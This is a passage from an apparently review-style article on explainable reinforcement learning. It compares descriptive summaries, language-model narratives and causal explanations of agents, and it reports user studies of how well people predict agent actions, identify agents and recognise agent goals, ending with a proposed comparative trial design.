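The same maze shows what a narrative can add. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. Langosco and colleagues trained it with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although it needed only half of them. The researchers described its strategy as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

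A table of totals, such as eight keys collected and four chests opened, would be the same for an agent that hoards keys and one that opens each chest as soon as it can. A counterfactual at one step might show that the agent would have turned right if the nearest key had been on the right. Dozens of such counterfactuals could be correct without showing that the agent hoards keys. A language model that reads the whole episode can describe the strategy in one sentence, as SySLLM did with the right-wall habit.

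But a name can make a strategy seem more general than it is. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to break a wall of bricks, and a popular explanation is that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways and found that the agent's saliency maps highlighted the tunnel more in some positions than in others. An agent that aimed at tunnels in general should respond to them anywhere, although saliency is only an indirect measure of aim. Atrey and colleagues also collected 46 claims based on saliency maps from 11 papers, and only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

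### The three kinds side by side

| | Descriptive summary | Generated narrative | Causal account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | What does the agent do, and how often? | What pattern or strategy might connect its actions? | What would change if an action or a feature were different? |
| Access needed | Traces, and Q-values for some selection rules | Traces in a form that a language model can read | The policy for altered inputs, and a simulator or causal model for consequences |
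| Typical error | The reader extends it to situations that nobody recorded | It includes a motive that the traces don't support | The experimenter changes the wrong feature, or several at once |
| Most informative use | Measuring how common a known habit is | Suggesting strategies that span many steps | Separating policies that behave alike in the records |
| Least informative use | Predicting behaviour in a new kind of room | Choosing between motives that fit the same traces | Estimating how often a behaviour occurs |

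## What users learn from each kind of explanation

People can learn nothing from an explanation even when it contains the right information, so researchers also test explanations on people. The best kind of explanation depends heavily on the task those people are given.

### What each test measures

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) argues that researchers should judge an explanation by whether it changes what people do. Ratings of clarity or satisfaction measure only what people think of it. The table lists the common tests. Its middle column is partly inference, since few studies have compared different kinds of explanation on the same test.

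| Test | What it favours | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the agent's next action | Accounts of single decisions, such as causal chains and tree paths | People may guess right without the explanation |
| Identify the agent or its goal | Clips and narratives that cover many steps | Researchers need several agents with known goals |
| Choose the better agent | Clips of moments with a lot at stake | Skill may be obvious from any footage |
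| Say what change would alter the action | Counterfactuals and other causal accounts | The explanation may contain the answer |
| Rate satisfaction | Fluent text | A false explanation can score well |

Predicting one action shows little about an agent that needs thousands of them to reach its goal. Gyevnar and Towers suggest asking about sub-goals instead, such as crossing the nearest bridge, but researchers have no agreed way to establish an agent's true sub-goal.

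Most of these tests don't work if the explanation contains the answer. If a narrative says "it is trying to open the door", a reader asked to name the agent's goal can copy that phrase. The score then measures whether the language model was right about the goal rather than what the reader understood.

Studies have mostly tested the three kinds of explanation differently, so good results in separate studies can't show which kind is best. The StarCraft II study tested whether causal chains helped people predict the agent's actions. Huber and colleagues tested whether clips helped people choose the better agent. The first MeanRESP study only asked people to rank explanations.

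### Text against clips

The SySLLM trial compared a generated narrative with a descriptive summary. Admoni and colleagues recruited 200 people online and analysed the answers of 192, excluding those who failed an attention check or finished implausibly fast. The trial used three agents from the *Unlock* world: the goal-directed one, the short-sighted one and one that acted at random. The language model wrote its text from 50 episodes, while HIGHLIGHTS-DIV chose 20 highlights from 300.

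In the first task, participants watched one agent for two minutes and then rated both summaries of it on eight scales, such as clarity and usefulness. The text summary scored higher on all eight (p < 10⁻³³ for the average), and 75.5% of participants preferred it. The preference averaged 5.97 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no preference.

In the second task, participants used a summary of an agent to identify it among three 20-second videos, once for each agent. Half received only text and half only clips. Both groups did better than guessing, but their accuracy did not differ significantly for the goal-directed agent (p = 0.31), the random agent (p = 0.41) or the short-sighted agent (p = 0.39).

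The trial was too small to show that text and clips work equally well. The 2025 version by Admoni and colleagues gives an odds ratio of 0.58 for the goal-directed agent, so one group's odds of answering correctly were 42% lower than the other's. Even that gap could not be distinguished from chance. The odds ratio for the short-sighted agent was 1.39, so the group that did better on the other two agents did worse on this one.

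The design may also have hidden a difference. In the first task, every participant had watched either the goal-directed or the short-sighted agent and seen both summaries of it, so they could rely on memory when that agent came up again.

Participants who read the text about the short-sighted agent were more confident in their answers than those who saw the clips (p = 0.0008), but not significantly more accurate. Confidence did not differ significantly for the other two agents.

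Some participants liked the text because they thought it explained why the agent acted as it did. One had noticed the agent turning at odd corners and wrote, "The summary explains why." Another considered the text objective and their own reading of the video subjective. But the language model wrote the text from captions alone, so it was also an interpretation, and participants could not see how much of it came from the recordings.

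The first participant may have meant only that the text connected the odd turns to a general habit, such as following the wall.

A narrative can improve users' predictions if it includes evidence about the decision it explains. Zhang and colleagues gave a language model a path through a decision tree and report that its explanations helped participants predict the agent's future actions more accurately. Participants found these explanations as helpful for prediction as ones written by a human expert.

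### Recognising an agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, compared four types of explanation on the same agents. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with a different reward:

- The first earned a point for every dot it ate.
- The second earned a point for every energy pill and every ghost it ate.
- The third earned half a point for every step it survived.
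- The fourth lost half a point for every step it survived, so it tried to die quickly.

In each question, participants received an explanation of one agent's behaviour in a particular situation and chose the agent's goal from the four options. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. The 100 participants each answered four questions for each type of explanation, giving 400 answers per type.

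One type of explanation was a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training. Another used text and a chart to show the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps. The remaining two were a sentence describing the agent's next action and a saliency map for that action. Participants rated each type from 1 to 5 after answering the four questions on it.

| Explanation | Correct goal | Ease of identifying the goal | Understanding |
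|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Predicted rewards | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Sentence on the next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Participants felt they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, but their answers using the sentence were little better than guesses. The predicted rewards ranked second for accuracy and last for both ease and understanding. Participants who rated a type of explanation higher for ease or understanding did not identify more goals with it.

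Only the video helped participants identify all four goals clearly more often than guessing would, with accuracy ranging from 40.5% for the dot-eating agent to 69.3% for the one that ate pills and ghosts. The predicted rewards helped mainly with the agent that tried to die, which participants identified 50.5% of the time. Only that agent had negative predicted rewards, so participants could recognize it by the minus sign.

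Participants identified the survival agent in 46.5% of cases, but the sentence may have helped less than this suggests, because they chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers about all four agents. Someone who chose it that often without reading the sentence would have been right about the survival agent 36% of the time.

The saliency maps misled people about the agents' goals. For every goal, the most common answer was wrong, and participants most often thought the agent trying to die was trying to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that the features people consider important for a goal differ from those the networks use. A map also doesn't show whether the agent is trying to reach a marked object or avoid it.

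Participants' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy only for the video explanations, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. This leaves out the five "very unconfident" answers, which are too few to be informative. With the sentence explanation, participants were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers, but only about 28% of those were right. Towers and colleagues report that two earlier studies that used agents trained on different rewards also found high confidence with poor accuracy.

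The survey had only four questions per type and no attention checks after the start, and some participants said the explanations confused them. The agents were also sometimes bad at pursuing their own goals. These problems could have lowered accuracy for every type, but they don't easily explain why participants did so much better with the video than with the sentence.

The study did not test a language-model narrative or a causal model, so it cannot be used to rank the three kinds of explanation. It does suggest that footage of several steps conveys an agent's goal better than information about one action, and that putting this information into words is not enough to make it useful.

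### Different decisions need different explanations

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, found that the best explanation can change from one decision to the next. They built a simple strategy game in which the agent had to attack one of four targets at each decision. Saliency maps showed which features of the game affected the agent's estimates. Reward bars split each Q-value into six parts, one for each type of reward:

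Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

For example, an attack worth 50 points might consist of 120 for destroying an enemy fort and −70 for damage to a friendly city. A user who sees only the total can't tell that the agent expects to harm its own side.

The 124 participants had never taken an AI course. They were split into four groups, which saw the maps, the bars, both or neither. For each of 14 decisions, participants first predicted the agent's choice, then saw what it did and any explanation their group received, so their predictions depended on what they had learned from earlier decisions. At the end they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions.

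People who saw both the maps and the bars gave significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). Those who saw only one of the two did not do significantly better than people who saw neither.

The bars also revealed a flaw in the agent. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that it predicted penalties for hitting its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. The agent had learned these estimates during training, when it sometimes attacked friendly targets at random. After training, it appeared to attack them only when it had no other option, so clips of its behaviour would probably not have revealed the flaw.

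The maps may have helped people notice that the agent changed tactics when it was about to die. Of the 15 participants who mentioned this, 10 had seen the maps. But about half of all participants saw maps, so the difference could easily be chance.

No type of explanation consistently improved people's predictions of the agent's decisions. For four of the decisions, at least 75% of people with no explanation predicted correctly, so explanations had little room to help. For three others, people with no explanation did best and those with both types did worst. Some people with both types tried to consider everything they had seen, while one participant without explanations correctly predicted an attack on the enemy with the least health. The group with both types also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

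But one decision depended on the agent's own health, and everyone who had seen only the reward bars got it wrong. Anderson and colleagues think these people needed the maps to see how much the agent's health mattered.

The group that described the agent best was the worst at predicting some of its actions. With only one of the two tests, the researchers might have reached a different conclusion about whether more explanation helps.

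### Comparing an agent with a familiar one

Many causal explanations contrast what the agent did with an alternative. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) tested whether a contrast makes a whole policy easier to understand.

Participants memorised how a player called Alice moves through a maze. She goes up if her vertical position is below 10 and down otherwise, but stays put if something blocks her way. Participants then used a decision tree to predict a second player's moves. A complete tree ended in an action on every path. A contrastive tree ended in "same as Alice" wherever the two players would act the same, and gave an action only where they differed.

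Small trees had 4 or 5 endpoints, and large trees had 9 or 10. People answered faster with complete trees when both trees were large and when only the contrastive tree was large. When both were small, the difference in speed was not significant, but people found the complete tree easier. Contrastive trees were never significantly better on any measure, even when they had about half as many endpoints. Accuracy was between 72% and 92%, with no significant differences.

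An obvious explanation is that a reader who reaches "same as Alice" must then work out what Alice would do. A user who asks why the key agent didn't walk straight to the door, by contrast, already has the alternative in mind. Readers also had to say only what the second player would do, not how the two players differed.

Contrasting two agents can help users choose between them. Narayanan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Amitai and Amir in which people chose the better agent more successfully from a summary of where the two agents disagreed than from a complete summary of each.

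The results apply mainly to people who are comfortable reading decision trees, because the researchers excluded 36 of the 87 participants for failing the practice questions. The policies were randomly generated rules rather than trained agents. The trees contained no information about causes, so the study tested the contrastive format but not whether causal information helps.

### Preference and accuracy

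In the SySLLM trial, people strongly preferred the text but did not identify agents significantly better with it. By contrast, the causal chains for StarCraft II and the summaries of robot teams improved people's answers but did not significantly change how well people felt they understood the agents. For the robot teams, Boggess and colleagues suggest this may be because participants were used to the flowchart layout of the policy graphs.

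Low ratings can be misleading too, so researchers can't correct for the gap by discounting high ratings. Ratings are still useful for predicting whether people will choose to read an explanation.

A persuasive explanation may also affect decisions without improving them. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues tested this with 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), though the study did not involve reinforcement-learning agents. Participants read facts about a person and judged either whether that person's income was above a threshold or whether that person would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction by the language model GPT-4o, and three quarters also read its explanation, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

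The explanations did not significantly affect accuracy (p = 0.44), but people followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone (p = 0.03). In an exploratory analysis, much of this extra reliance was on wrong predictions. The extremely persuasive style slowed people's decisions. It did not increase reliance further, perhaps because people found it unconvincing.

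About 30% of participants outperformed GPT-4o when they saw only its prediction, compared with about 31% with a neutral explanation and 22.5% and 23.8% with the two persuasive styles. Marusich and colleagues found that these differences were not statistically significant.

The result may not carry over to supervising an agent that acts over many steps, which is quite different from judging a student's prospects from a table. If it does, a fluent narrative could make a supervisor slower to take control of a car that is about to make a mistake. A trial that measured only satisfaction would not detect this delay.

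### How to compare all three kinds

A limited search of papers from 2025 onwards found no study that tested descriptive summaries, generated narratives and causal accounts on the same agents. User studies of any kind are fairly rare in this field. Towers et al. cite a survey by Milani et al. in which only 16 of 74 papers included one.

To settle the comparison, a trial would need agents whose differences the researchers already know. They could use the two policies from the yellow-key example, one that heads for the key and one that heads for anything yellow, and add an agent that sometimes returns to its starting tile. They would get the correct answers by running the agents in test rooms beforehand.

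Participants would be split at random into groups with equal reading time. One group would see only ordinary footage, as a baseline, and the others would also receive an explanation. Everyone would answer the same questions:

- What will the agent do next in a familiar kind of room?
- What will it do if the key is a different colour?
- In how many of 100 episodes will it return to its starting tile?
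- Which agent would you choose for a building where the keys have many colours?

Users would state their confidence after each answer and rate the explanation at the end. No explanation should contain the answer to a question. For example, if a causal explanation reports what happened with a blue key, the question should involve a yellow ball near the key instead.

The trial should also separate the evidence in an explanation from the way it is presented. SySLLM's text differed from the clips in both its medium and its amount of interpretation, so its popularity could be due to either. Four explanation groups would help to separate these effects:

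| | Clips and tables | Prose by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | Descriptive summary | Generated narrative |
| Recordings and interventions | Causal account | Causal account in prose |

If readers answer better from prose than from clips and tables based on the same evidence, the advantage comes from the presentation. The evidence itself helps if interventions improve answers in both formats. Researchers should test several narratives for each agent, because a language model's text varies between runs. They should also mark any false claims in advance so that they can check whether readers believed them.

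To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 65% correct answers on one question, at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 170 people in each group. The SySLLM trial had roughly 96 per group in its identification task. Asking each person several questions of the same type would reduce the number of people needed.

The question about a key of a different colour would be the most revealing. Recordings from the training rooms can't distinguish the two policies, so if people who read the narrative are more confident in their answers than people who watched the clips, the evidence doesn't justify their extra confidence.
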